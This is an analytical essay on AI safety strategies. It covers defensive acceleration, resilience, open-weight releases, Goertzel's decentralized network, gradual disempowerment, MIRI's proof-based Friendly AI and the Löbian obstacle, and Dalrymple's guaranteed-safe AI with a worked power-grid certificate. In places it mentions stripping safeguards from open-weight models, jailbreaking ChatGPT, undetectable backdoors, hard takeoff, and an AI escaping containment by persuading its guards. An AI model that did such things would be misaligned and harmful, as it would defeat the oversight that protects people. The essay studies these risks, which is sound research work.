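In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes that people first develop technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power. He calls this approach "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". Better air filtration in public buildings would be one example, since it protects against both natural and engineered diseases and is hard to use as a weapon.

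Besides defence, Buterin wants to make users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm, and to create a global "soft pause" mechanism in industrial computing hardware, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. Somebody would have to control that mechanism, so even defensive acceleration includes a central way to slow AI development.

The resilience argument is more about institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had argued for measures to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them or repair the damage.

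In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan make the detailed case for spreading defences across many organisations. They argue that limits on who may have a technology depend on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons have one in enriched uranium, but AI techniques are widely known, and openly available models trail the best by a few months at most. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could fail all at once and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared, while distributed defences would still work.

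Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. Programs that find software flaws automatically have far outperformed people for years, and anybody can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. This example probably understates how much AI changes security, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview can also do much of the skilled work of turning a flaw into an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a difficult transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, and want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of those systems.

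Biology is harder to defend than software because nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading, whereas a software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can track dangerous materials and require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Dalrymple would also use AI to mass-produce protective equipment. He would prove that a factory's robots can make only masks, because proving that a genetic sequence is harmless is very difficult.

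These measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having whoever builds AI. But governments have to pay for them before an attack, and screening protects people only if nearly every supplier does it, which requires a common rule for DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, all of which the US government finds difficult, but they think it should learn to do these things well. A government that doubts it can do so in time has more reason to restrict the most dangerous models, at least until the defences are ready.

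### When an open-weight release is safe

Open-weight models help with several of these defences. Researchers can study them in detail, and a hospital can use one to test its network without sending confidential data to a company. But *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* warns that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, especially if its weights are open. One way is to train it further on examples of complying with harmful requests.

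Closed models are not secure either, because users can trick them into ignoring their safeguards and thieves can steal them. But their developers can watch for misuse, close an account, and repair a flaw for all users at once, options that the developer of an open-weight model gives up.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should therefore ask what the model could do once someone removes its safeguards. The release adds little danger if the model without safeguards would give attackers little they do not already have, but if it would give them a lot, the release is safe only if defenders have already prepared. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, which may be enough time for a large software company to fix its products but is not enough for a hospital to replace old equipment or a country to stockpile masks. Defenders get even less warning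 if the closed model's developer does not disclose the danger.

### Goertzel's network

Ben Goertzel now proposes a form of open development that would make it hard to copy an AI and use it alone. In a 2010 essay, he had disputed the Singularity Institute's demand for provably safe AI. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (June 2026) replies to Anthropic, which wanted the option of a coordinated slowdown, and to OpenAI, which wanted the United States to lead. It argues that how the speed of AI development and the number of developers affect safety depends on seven conditions, which Goertzel calls "hinges".

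His own system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and an evolutionary method for improving programs. It would run on a worldwide network with no central owner, coordinated by a blockchain called ASI Chain.

| Condition | What it asks | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centres that governments can watch? | No, Hyperon can run on scattered, ordinary computers |
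| Observability | Can people see what the system is doing and whether it has changed itself? | People can read its reasoning steps and programs |
| Takeoff | Will self-improvement speed up gradually or suddenly? | Nobody knows, but people can follow Hyperon's small steps |
| Forkability | Can somebody split off a copy and use it alone? | A copy loses the live network's shared knowledge |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a breakaway group? | Yes, because more participants make it improve faster |
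| Offence–defence | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Many participants can find and repair flaws together |
| Stewardship | Are the people in charge well-intentioned and competent? | Participants share control within constitutional limits |

Whether central control is possible depends largely on whether advanced AI needs large data centres. Goertzel says that governments could not enforce a pause if AGI ran on ordinary computers. But today's leading models need enormous data centres, and his project, Hyperon, has not yet produced anything comparable. His argument works best as advice for a world in which AGI no longer needs large data centres. If Hyperon succeeded, it would help to create that world and remove a means of control that governments still have.

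Goertzel calls forkability, the ability of others to copy a system and run their own version, the crux. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes protecting the part of Hyperon that chooses the next reasoning step, because a copy without it would be much less capable. The network would use secret sharing to split this component among many computers, so that no single computer would hold all of it.

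To hide the number 7 by secret sharing, a developer could choose a line that starts at that height, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give three computers one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7, but a single point fits a line starting at any height. Hyperon's computers would also use secure multiparty computation, which calculates a joint result without revealing the separate pieces. They would learn only the next step, so no computer would ever hold the complete component for somebody to steal.

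Goertzel lists several ways around this protection. An attacker could observe the network for a long time and train an imitation, create enough false identities to take over a group of computers, or find a carelessly written log that exposes the secret. The network would also be easier to copy early on, before it had accumulated much shared knowledge. And the method doesn't stop authorised participants from misusing the system. Goertzel would therefore require broad approval and human review for tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, which would in effect let participants veto each other's most dangerous work.

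He concedes three weaknesses in the wider argument:

- An attacker may need an advantage in only one field. Goertzel imagines a group that designs a bioweapon with an AI a tenth as intelligent as the global network, and hides in a bunker while it spreads.
- A state or another determined opponent with enough resources might rebuild the network's advantages outside it.
- Rich participants could capture the network's government, and nobody has yet shown how to prevent this.

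The bioweapon example is the most damaging, because a network can be far ahead in general and still fail to stop such an attack. Goertzel replies that secrecy within large companies would not reliably prevent one either, given espionage and reverse engineering. This is a fair point about several competing companies, but it is weaker against a global limit on computing power, which he thinks could not be enforced without worldwide surveillance.

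Goertzel has a considerable stake in the answer. He is chief executive of SingularityNET, the organisation behind much of this technology, and a founding member of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, whose ecosystem uses cryptocurrency tokens, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*. He openly acknowledges his stake and says that the network's early creators will be able to profit. His argument may still be right, but he chose the seven conditions and judged how well his own system meets them.

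### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if defenders stopped every attack and no AI system rebelled, competition could leave people with little control over their future. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen. Economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces more of these, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want.

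Suppose a company keeps human managers in charge of important decisions while its competitors hand those decisions to faster and cheaper AI systems. The cautious company loses customers and eventually has to follow. Its managers may all dislike the result, but none can prevent it alone. A government faces similar pressure if its rivals use AI to run their armies and economies. Every system could be doing what its owner asked, so inspectors or a coalition of aligned AI systems might find nothing to correct.

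A single project would face less of this pressure and could choose to move slowly. But the people who ran it would need everybody else less, so the public could lose influence in that case too.

Dalrymple considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans inevitable and not necessarily bad, which amounts to accepting the problem. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI has effects, which would give institutions time to reform. That limit would weaken if organisations succeeded by removing people. Goertzel expects rich countries to support people who lose their jobs through something like a basic income, but asks who would pay for one in the Central African Republic. A basic income would also give its recipients no influence over the systems that paid it.

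*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests using AI to make agreements easier. Personal AI agents could find people with compatible interests, negotiate terms and monitor whether everyone complied. If the agents could read each other's code, they could check in advance whether the others would keep an agreement. Competing companies might then agree to leave certain decisions to people. But the agreement would have to include nearly all of them, because any company that stayed out could undercut the rest.

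## Proofs that a self-improving AI keeps its goals

The Singularity Institute expected one AI system to get so far ahead of the rest that neither rivals nor agreements could restrain it. The outcome would then depend on that system's goals, and on whether they stayed the same after it had rewritten its own code many times. For more than a decade the institute, later renamed MIRI, looked for a way to prove that a system's goals would survive this rewriting.

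### Friendly AI and the first mover

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it improves past the human level. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being stupid, misinformed or locked up, because a clever enough AI would get around it. The AI had to want to be Friendly and keep wanting it. He compared such an AI to Gandhi, who could have become evil but had no reason to, since people would have suffered. An AI with good goals would likewise see that corrupting them was a bad idea.

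In 2001, he planned to check this mostly through careful design and tests. In a "wisdom tournament", programmers would feed a version of the AI false information, plant bugs in its code and shut down half its mind to see whether it still made good decisions. Formal proof became important to him later.

He opposed regulation. He thought a review board could help only if it understood safety better than at least one leading project, and meanwhile it would impose its ideas on every project that understood more than it did. He trusted that the brightest researchers would be in the lead. He also thought nobody could write a law that would both be enforceable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. If a law required modular code, for example, programmers who didn't grasp the idea would write code that only looked modular.

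Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 that "we" must give up dangerous technologies such as AI. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. Even if most countries banned AI, he said, computers would keep getting cheaper until a hostile state, then a small faction and finally a lone hacker could build it. He preferred to support the projects he liked, and the institute started one of its own. He expected that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the effort of building it, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one. This would not hold if computing power became so plentiful that people could evolve an AI instead of designing it. Safety would then take most of the effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that world, but not a hundred.

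He also doubted that many superintelligences could coexist for long. Most might be good, but sooner or later somebody would create an aggressor. If each superintelligence has an independent probability p of being one, the chance of at least one among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. He therefore thought that the first Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a single operating system for the whole Solar System that left people alone unless they tried to hurt someone. The AI itself would decide whether to take that role, and it might conclude that no one entity should have so much power. So developers would work without central control, but the AI they built could exercise more of it than any treaty proposal involves.

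Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone refuses, a majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, and a local strategy needs only one group. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing global politics.

The right strategy depended on how much damage one bad AI could do. If a single AI could not cause a global catastrophe, it would be enough for most AI systems to be Friendly. Laws might help by requiring researchers to report their safety plans or by penalising those whose AI caused damage. This was a softer position on regulation than he had taken in 2001. If the first AI to cross some threshold would determine the future, one group could save everyone by building a Friendly AI, but it would have to succeed on its first attempt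 and before anyone less careful crossed the threshold. In the worst case, any new AI could destroy humanity and no Friendly AI could stop people from building more. Survival would then require everyone to cooperate, and he thought humanity would be doomed.

Yudkowsky planned for the case in which one project gets far ahead of the others. He and Hanson disagreed that year about whether this could happen, but Yudkowsky argued that a group prepared for a sudden jump could adapt to slow progress, while a group prepared only for slow progress would get no second chance if a jump came. This is a reasonable argument for doing the research early, but a weaker one for trying to finish first, because it gives every group that believes it is the most careful a reason to hurry, and the group most confident in its own care may be wrong.

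### Hibbard's objection

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the Singularity Institute had left out politics. He argued that well-meaning individual researchers might make the breakthroughs, but corporations and governments would own the five-billion-dollar computers that ran the most dangerous systems. Corporations would build AI for profit, and governments would build it for political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could make them serve everybody's interests, by pressing for regulation and an agency to monitor AI development. He compared such regulation to the rules on dangerous cars, household chemicals and pollution. He also noted that the institute's guidelines never defined terms such as "good" and "valid", so a rich owner could define them to suit itself.

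In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) interpreted the institute's implicit plan as building AI before anyone else. He found it hard to imagine a small group beating Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He said this had happened in 1977 to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Hibbard also argued that if the institute's AI could not work out what humanity wanted and declined to create a superintelligence, nothing would prevent somebody else from creating one.

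Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful AI, and the institute never came close to building AGI. But the regulatory agency Hibbard proposed would need a definition of safe AI that it could check, and Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone could write one applied to the agency as much as to Congress. A limit on computing power avoids this problem, because an inspector can count chips without a definition of Friendliness.

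### A thousand rewrites

Proof seemed necessary because a self-improving AI would rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite independently had a 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, and nothing repaired the damage later, the chance of the goals surviving 1,000 rewrites would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes an AI making a million successive changes to itself. If the total risk of the AI losing its original goals is to stay at 1%, each change can carry a risk of only about one in a hundred million. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low, since even 300 million independent rewrites without a failure would give only 95% confidence that the rate was below that level.

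MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 post, reprints a 2005 comment in which Yudkowsky pointed out that if a proof system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. A rewrite with a valid proof can go wrong only if one of the underlying assumptions is false, such as the specification or the description of the computer. Every rewrite relies on the same assumptions, so a 0.1% chance that one of them is false means a total risk of 0.1%, whether the AI rewrites itself once or a million times.

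Such a guarantee would cover what the AI was trying to do, but not whether it succeeded. Yudkowsky and Shulman's paper compares this to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Inspecting its code could not have shown that it would win, but might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. The distinction matters because an AI can replace a tactic that fails but has no reason to undo a change in its goals.

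The 63% figure depends on the risk staying the same with every rewrite. If the AI got better at checking its work, and each rewrite was 1% less risky than the last, the total risk over 1,000 rewrites would be just under 10%. The risk could also rise, since a more complicated mind may be harder to check. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that modifications that were provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic, were "the only way I can see" to aim precisely enough at a Friendly AI. People who expected slower progress had less reason to agree, because they thought there would be time to notice and repair damage.

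### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI called A controls the water tank and opens a valve only after proving, in a proof system T (a fixed set of axioms and rules of reasoning), that the tank will not overflow. A is about to hand over to a faster controller, B, which follows the same rule and also uses T. A can't predict which valves B will open, because B is better at the job. It has to rely on a general argument that whatever B does will be safe, because B acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true.

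The weak point is the claim that whatever T proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about itself. If □P means "T proves P", then A needs T to prove □P → P (if T proves P, then P is true) for every statement P about which actions are safe. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T also proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if T proves L, then P is true", or □L → P.

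1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. If T proves L, then it proves □L → P, because that is what L means. It also proves □L, because it can verify its own proof of L. From these two it proves P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is what L means, so T has proved L.
5. T can verify that it has proved L, so it proves □L. With □L → P, it proves P.

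Now let P be "0 = 1". If T proved, for every statement, that the statement is true whenever T proves it, then T would prove that 0 = 1. A system that proves 0 = 1 can prove anything, including that every valve is always safe to open.

The theorem still allows A to approve an action that it has already proved safe. This is little help, because A would have to do all of B's thinking in advance. A needs to trust that B will apply its greater intelligence to the same goals, even though A cannot predict what B will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of trust "Vingean reflection".

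A could get around the theorem by using a stronger system than B. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A controller that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. A controller that uses T₀ can't approve any successor in this way, so an AI that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can rewrite itself only 1,000 times.

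Adding another system above all the numbered ones would still allow only a finite number of rewrites. The AI's first successor would have to use one of the numbered systems, and each later successor would have to use a lower-numbered one. The AI would also be able to prove less after every rewrite, although self-improvement is meant to make it more capable.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem also arises outside arithmetic. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use a few standard logics to describe what an agent knows or believes. These logics become inconsistent once the agent can form self-referring sentences like L. The paper proposes two new logics that avoid this but give up some of the standard assumptions about knowledge and belief.

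### Partial repairs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They called an AI "tiling" if it would approve a successor very similar to itself, so that the pattern could repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. They found ways round the obstacle but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem.

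One of these methods, which the mathematician Benja Fallenstein had suggested, adds an unspecified whole number K to the proof system. The system assumes only that whatever it proves about K is true of K − 1, not that everything it proves is true.

In the tank example, A must prove that the tank will be safe for the next K minutes. Suppose it hands over to B after one minute. B acts only if it can prove, in the same system, that the tank will be safe for K minutes from then on. The weaker assumption lets A conclude that the tank will be safe for K − 1 minutes after the handover. Adding the minute before the handover gives the K minutes that A had to prove. B can approve a third controller by the same argument, and the proof system never gets weaker. The drawback is that no controller can prove that the tank will be safe forever, only that it will be safe for some number of minutes that the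 controller can't name.

Too much trust between versions also causes trouble. Suppose an AI has to press a button once, and it doesn't matter when. Each version can reason that it can wait, because its successor will make sure the button gets pressed. If every version trusts the next, none ever presses it. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox, and warns that agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but untrustworthy.

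*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the second agent think but not act, so the first agent doesn't have to vouch in advance for every judgement its successor might make. For a self-modifying AI, this could mean letting it rewrite only certain parts of its code. But this would limit how much the AI could improve, and programmers would have to know which parts it could safely rewrite.

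Even a full solution might provide less certainty than it seemed to. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent which proves things about the world must first make assumptions about how likely different environments are and how reliable its memory is, so its conclusions are no more certain than another agent's statistical estimates. This objection is much weaker against proofs about the AI's own code, which were the ones Yudkowsky mainly wanted, because a computer chip is a far more predictable environment than the world outside it.

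The next step was to replace strict proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises these probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explained the idea through a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

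Suppose the reasoner prices a long series of difficult statements at 50 cents each, and 90% of them turn out to be true, with no pattern that anyone can quickly detect. A trader who bought a share in every statement would gain an average of 40 cents a share. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually raise its prices to about 90 cents. It can do this long before it can prove the individual statements.

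The market also handles self-reference. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and at 60 cents it would be false and they would sell it. The price therefore settles extremely close to 50 cents, and no contradiction arises. This means a logical inductor can trust its own reasoning a good deal. It expects its later judgements to be mostly right, which is a weaker claim than the one Löb's theorem rules out.

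The definition of a logical inductor, though, falls well short of guaranteeing safety. It rules out unlimited losses but allows any finite number of serious mistakes, one of which might be a bad rewrite. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it produces beliefs but doesn't choose actions. Three years later, *Embedded Agency* reported that the results on trusting a successor still applied only to limited kinds of agents, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome.

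### Goertzel's doubts about proof

Some people close to the institute thought that nobody should build AGI without a proof of safety. In 2010 Ben Goertzel, who had held the title of director of research there, wrote about OpenCog, his own AGI project. Commenters told him that he was going to kill everyone. He replied in an essay that IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, has on its website. He called the belief behind their comments the "Scary Idea", and as he could not find a clear argument for it, he put one together from four premises:

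- A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly come to have little respect for them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, is fairly likely and people would have little hope of stopping it.
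- A hard takeoff is very likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but not certain, since great intelligence might bring some empathy. He doubted that human values were fragile, because they have changed greatly over time and take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after AI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on how a takeoff from an apparently friendly AI would end, and wanted to learn from experiments with early AGI systems.

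The claim about random minds also matters less than it seems to, because developers don't choose minds at random. They train an AI towards the behaviour they want, so what matters is how far the result misses. But the danger can still be large even if the premises are doubtful. Somebody who thinks a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of ending badly if it does, should put the risk at 25%. That is well short of "highly likely", but few people would accept that risk from any other technology. Goertzel weighed the risk against the harm of waiting, since people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure. He was more worried about malicious people with early AGI systems than about a hard takeoff.

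He had three doubts about provably safe AGI itself. First, a proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, and its relevance to a real one depends on physics that scientists may later revise. Second, nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a precise goal, because people understand their values largely through experience and empathy, which are hard to formalize. Third, even with a precise goal, he doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI with realistic computing power would keep to it. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with such limited computing power would be somewhat unpredictable.

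Goertzel's GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture) is a design for an AI that improves itself while keeping its goal. One component searches for better programs for the AI to run, and another tests whether each candidate would serve the goal better than the current program. In the basic version, the goal and the testing component stay fixed, but the AI can change nearly everything else about how it works. Goertzel saw GOLEM as a possible path to provably safe AGI, and as closer to one than anything the institute had published, but he thought it would waste far too much computing power for anyone to build it. The tests would also be only as good as the AI's predictions of what each new program would do.

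MIRI's 2013 post, written partly to correct the impression that proofs would remove all risk, accepts much of this. Its main examples come from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system efficiently could also factor very large numbers efficiently. Mathematicians assumed that factoring was hard but had not proved it. Ron Rivest then pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message, which Rabin's proof did not cover. Attackers have broken other systems by measuring how much power a computer uses. In 2007 researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. The proof contained an error, and two years later another team showed that the scheme was easy to break.

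The post concludes that nobody can be completely certain that the specification captures everything people care about or that the proof has no mistakes. Specifying friendliness also looks much harder than specifying security, because it requires much more philosophy. The post suggests that developers might need to prove only the top layer of an AGI, which controls the rest. MIRI and Goertzel therefore agreed on most of the limits of proof, but MIRI made a much stronger claim about doing without it: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The post gives no argument for "definitely". The calculation about repeated rewrites is the closest to one, but it gives a high risk only under assumptions that may be false.

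Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a debate about AGI, with the points he and Goertzel agreed on. One was that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

### From proofs to a halt

The AI that companies went on to build consists mostly of neural networks, which, unlike the agents in these proofs, do not choose their actions by searching for proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical design from the 2000s, changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Programs that rewrite themselves now rely on tests instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes a practical approximation of his design. Coding agents edit their own code, and the system judges an agent's potential by how well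 its descendants score on programming tests. These scores measure ability, so an agent with corrupted goals could do as well as any other.

Proofs may still be useful for AI that modifies itself. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), argues that if a program must supply a proof with every change it makes to itself, people can prove things about the whole system even as it changes. She thinks progress in verification and language models makes this approach worth revisiting. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle as long as a fixed program checks the proofs. It becomes one if the AI is allowed to replace the checker too, because the AI would then have to show that the new checker was trustworthy.

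By then MIRI had changed direction three times. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI had been expanding a new research programme alongside its older mathematical work and would keep most of its results private by default. The programme looked for ways to build AI that people could understand and align from the start. MIRI worried that its findings might help others build AGI sooner. It also believed that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish. Outsiders therefore could not check the private work or build on it.

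In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the organisation's main effort, and they had nothing ready to take its place.

In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, because the field had made too little progress while AI advanced quickly. The public and governments had also become more willing to listen since the release of ChatGPT. MIRI's new aim was an international halt to AI development, and later that year it parted ways with its team working on the mathematical theory of agents.

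This was close to the relinquishment that Yudkowsky had called impossible in 2001. As late as 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the benefits of AI and the advantage it gave over competitors would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Those pressures are at least as strong today. MIRI changed its mind mainly because it had lost hope in the alternative, which is a weaker reason than evidence that a halt would work. But a halt is more practical than it looked in 2001, because the leading models still need huge data centres that governments can find and inspect. Yudkowsky had expected ordinary computers to become powerful enough for a lone hacker to build AI.

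## World models, specifications and verifiers

MIRI wanted a proof about what an AI would want. Other researchers have since tried to prove that an AI's work will do no serious harm, whatever the AI wants. Dalrymple, who led much of this research, compared dangerous AI to uranium in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Engineers can't make uranium harmless, but they can put it in a containment vessel and get useful power out. A powerful AI would likewise stay inside a sealed computer system. Only finished pieces of work would leave, such as a program, a design or a small neural network that does one job, and each would need a proof that it met a specification. A component called a gatekeeper would check the proof and release the work only if the proof was valid.

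This avoids some of the difficulties that MIRI ran into. The AI never has to show that a smarter successor can be trusted, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Nobody has to work out whether an AI produced a dangerous plan because it has the wrong goals or because it is deceiving its makers, since a plan that fails the check is not released in either case.

Dalrymple thinks containment is the easy part, whereas Yudkowsky had rejected safeguards that depend on locking an AI up. Dalrymple expects that a well-built container could hold even a superintelligence for another 20 or 30 years, though he accepts that the highest level of computer security is not yet achievable. He is confident partly because the AI could output only proved answers, which would give it no chance to talk its guards into releasing it.

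### Three parts and a bound

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. Together the three parts support a statement of this form: under world model W, the chance that the system violates specification S is at most ε. In symbols,

P(system violates S, under W) ≤ ε

For the water tank, W was the equation for the water level, S was "the level never passes M", and ε was zero. Few systems are that simple, so ε is usually a small positive number.

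W can also be a set of models. Nobody can predict exactly when a household will switch on its kettle, and even the probability may be hard to estimate. The world model can instead list everything the household might do, without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then prove the bound for every action on the list. This makes the proof harder to find, but it removes the need for an accurate model of human behaviour, which would practically be an AGI.

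Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. The table gives three points from each.

| Part | Low on the scale | Further up | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Experts have audited every cause and effect in the model | The specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary |
| Specification | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Engineers write formal rules for a few limited properties | The specification covers everything people might want |
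| Verifier | Engineers run whatever tests seem useful | An estimate would become exact with unlimited computing time | A proof bounds the risk and is short enough for people to read |

"Guaranteed" therefore covers a wide range of claims. The definition even allows an estimate that becomes exact only with unlimited computing time, and that could be badly wrong when someone has to make a decision. A proved bound is much more useful. People do not have to understand the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it, but they do have to understand W and S.

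Dalrymple and colleagues don't think tests alone can give this kind of assurance. OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger.

### A certificate for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) suggests balancing an electricity grid as one way to demonstrate a gatekeeper. A much simplified grid is enough to show how an engineer gets from a model to a certificate.

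The British grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less, and a large deviation can cause a blackout. Suppose a small neural network decides every second how much power a battery should add or absorb.

Let x be the deviation from 50 hertz. In the world model, the battery first changes x to y. Random changes in supply and demand then add a disturbance w, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of at most 0.0005 hertz. The specification requires the deviation to stay below 0.5 hertz for the next hour (3,600 seconds).

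The proof uses a danger score, 4x². The score is zero at exactly 50 hertz and reaches 1 when the deviation reaches 0.5. The verifier has to establish just one fact about the neural network, which is that the battery never makes the deviation larger (y² ≤ x²). It has to do this for every x within the limits, and that is feasible for a small network. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The average score one second later is 4y² plus 4 times the variance of w. The second term is at most 4 × 0.0005², or one millionth, so the score rises by at most a millionth per second on average.
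2. If the grid starts at exactly 50 hertz, the average score after 3,600 seconds is at most 0.0036. (If the deviation reaches 0.5 hertz, the calculation freezes the score there, so that a later recovery cannot hide the violation.)
3. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every case where a violation has occurred. The average score is therefore at least as large as the probability of a violation, so that probability is at most 0.0036.

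This gives ε = 0.36%. The certificate consists of the danger score and the proof about the battery. Anyone who has the world model can check it without knowing how the neural network was trained or trusting whoever trained it. A real grid has too many parts for an engineer to guess a suitable score, so Dalrymple wants powerful AI to search for certificates and a simple, verified program to check them.

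A bound of 0.36% an hour is far too weak for a national grid, since it would allow about 30 violations a year. The bound is this weak because the world model permits rare but violent shocks. For example, a jump of 0.5 hertz once in a million seconds is consistent with the standard deviation. If the engineers can also assume that no disturbance moves the frequency by more than 0.005 hertz in a second, a different danger score brings the bound for the same controller well below one in a million.

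### When the world model is wrong

A large power station can fail without warning and break that last assumption. Suppose the engineers put the chance that the world model is wrong at 1%, and the verifier has proved a bound of one in a million for the case where it is right. The total risk is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

The proof does not cover the 1% of cases where the model is wrong. The controller might cope with all of them or none. If it fails in half, the total risk is 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the certified figure. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion would hardly change this total. Halving the chance of a modelling error would cut it nearly in half, so once ε is small, most of the effort should go into improving the model.

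The chance that the model has gone wrong also grows over time. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, if that chance is at most δ at each step, a proved guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in 100,000 per second, the grid's guarantee holds for an hour with probability at least 96.5%, but for a day the lower bound is only 42%.

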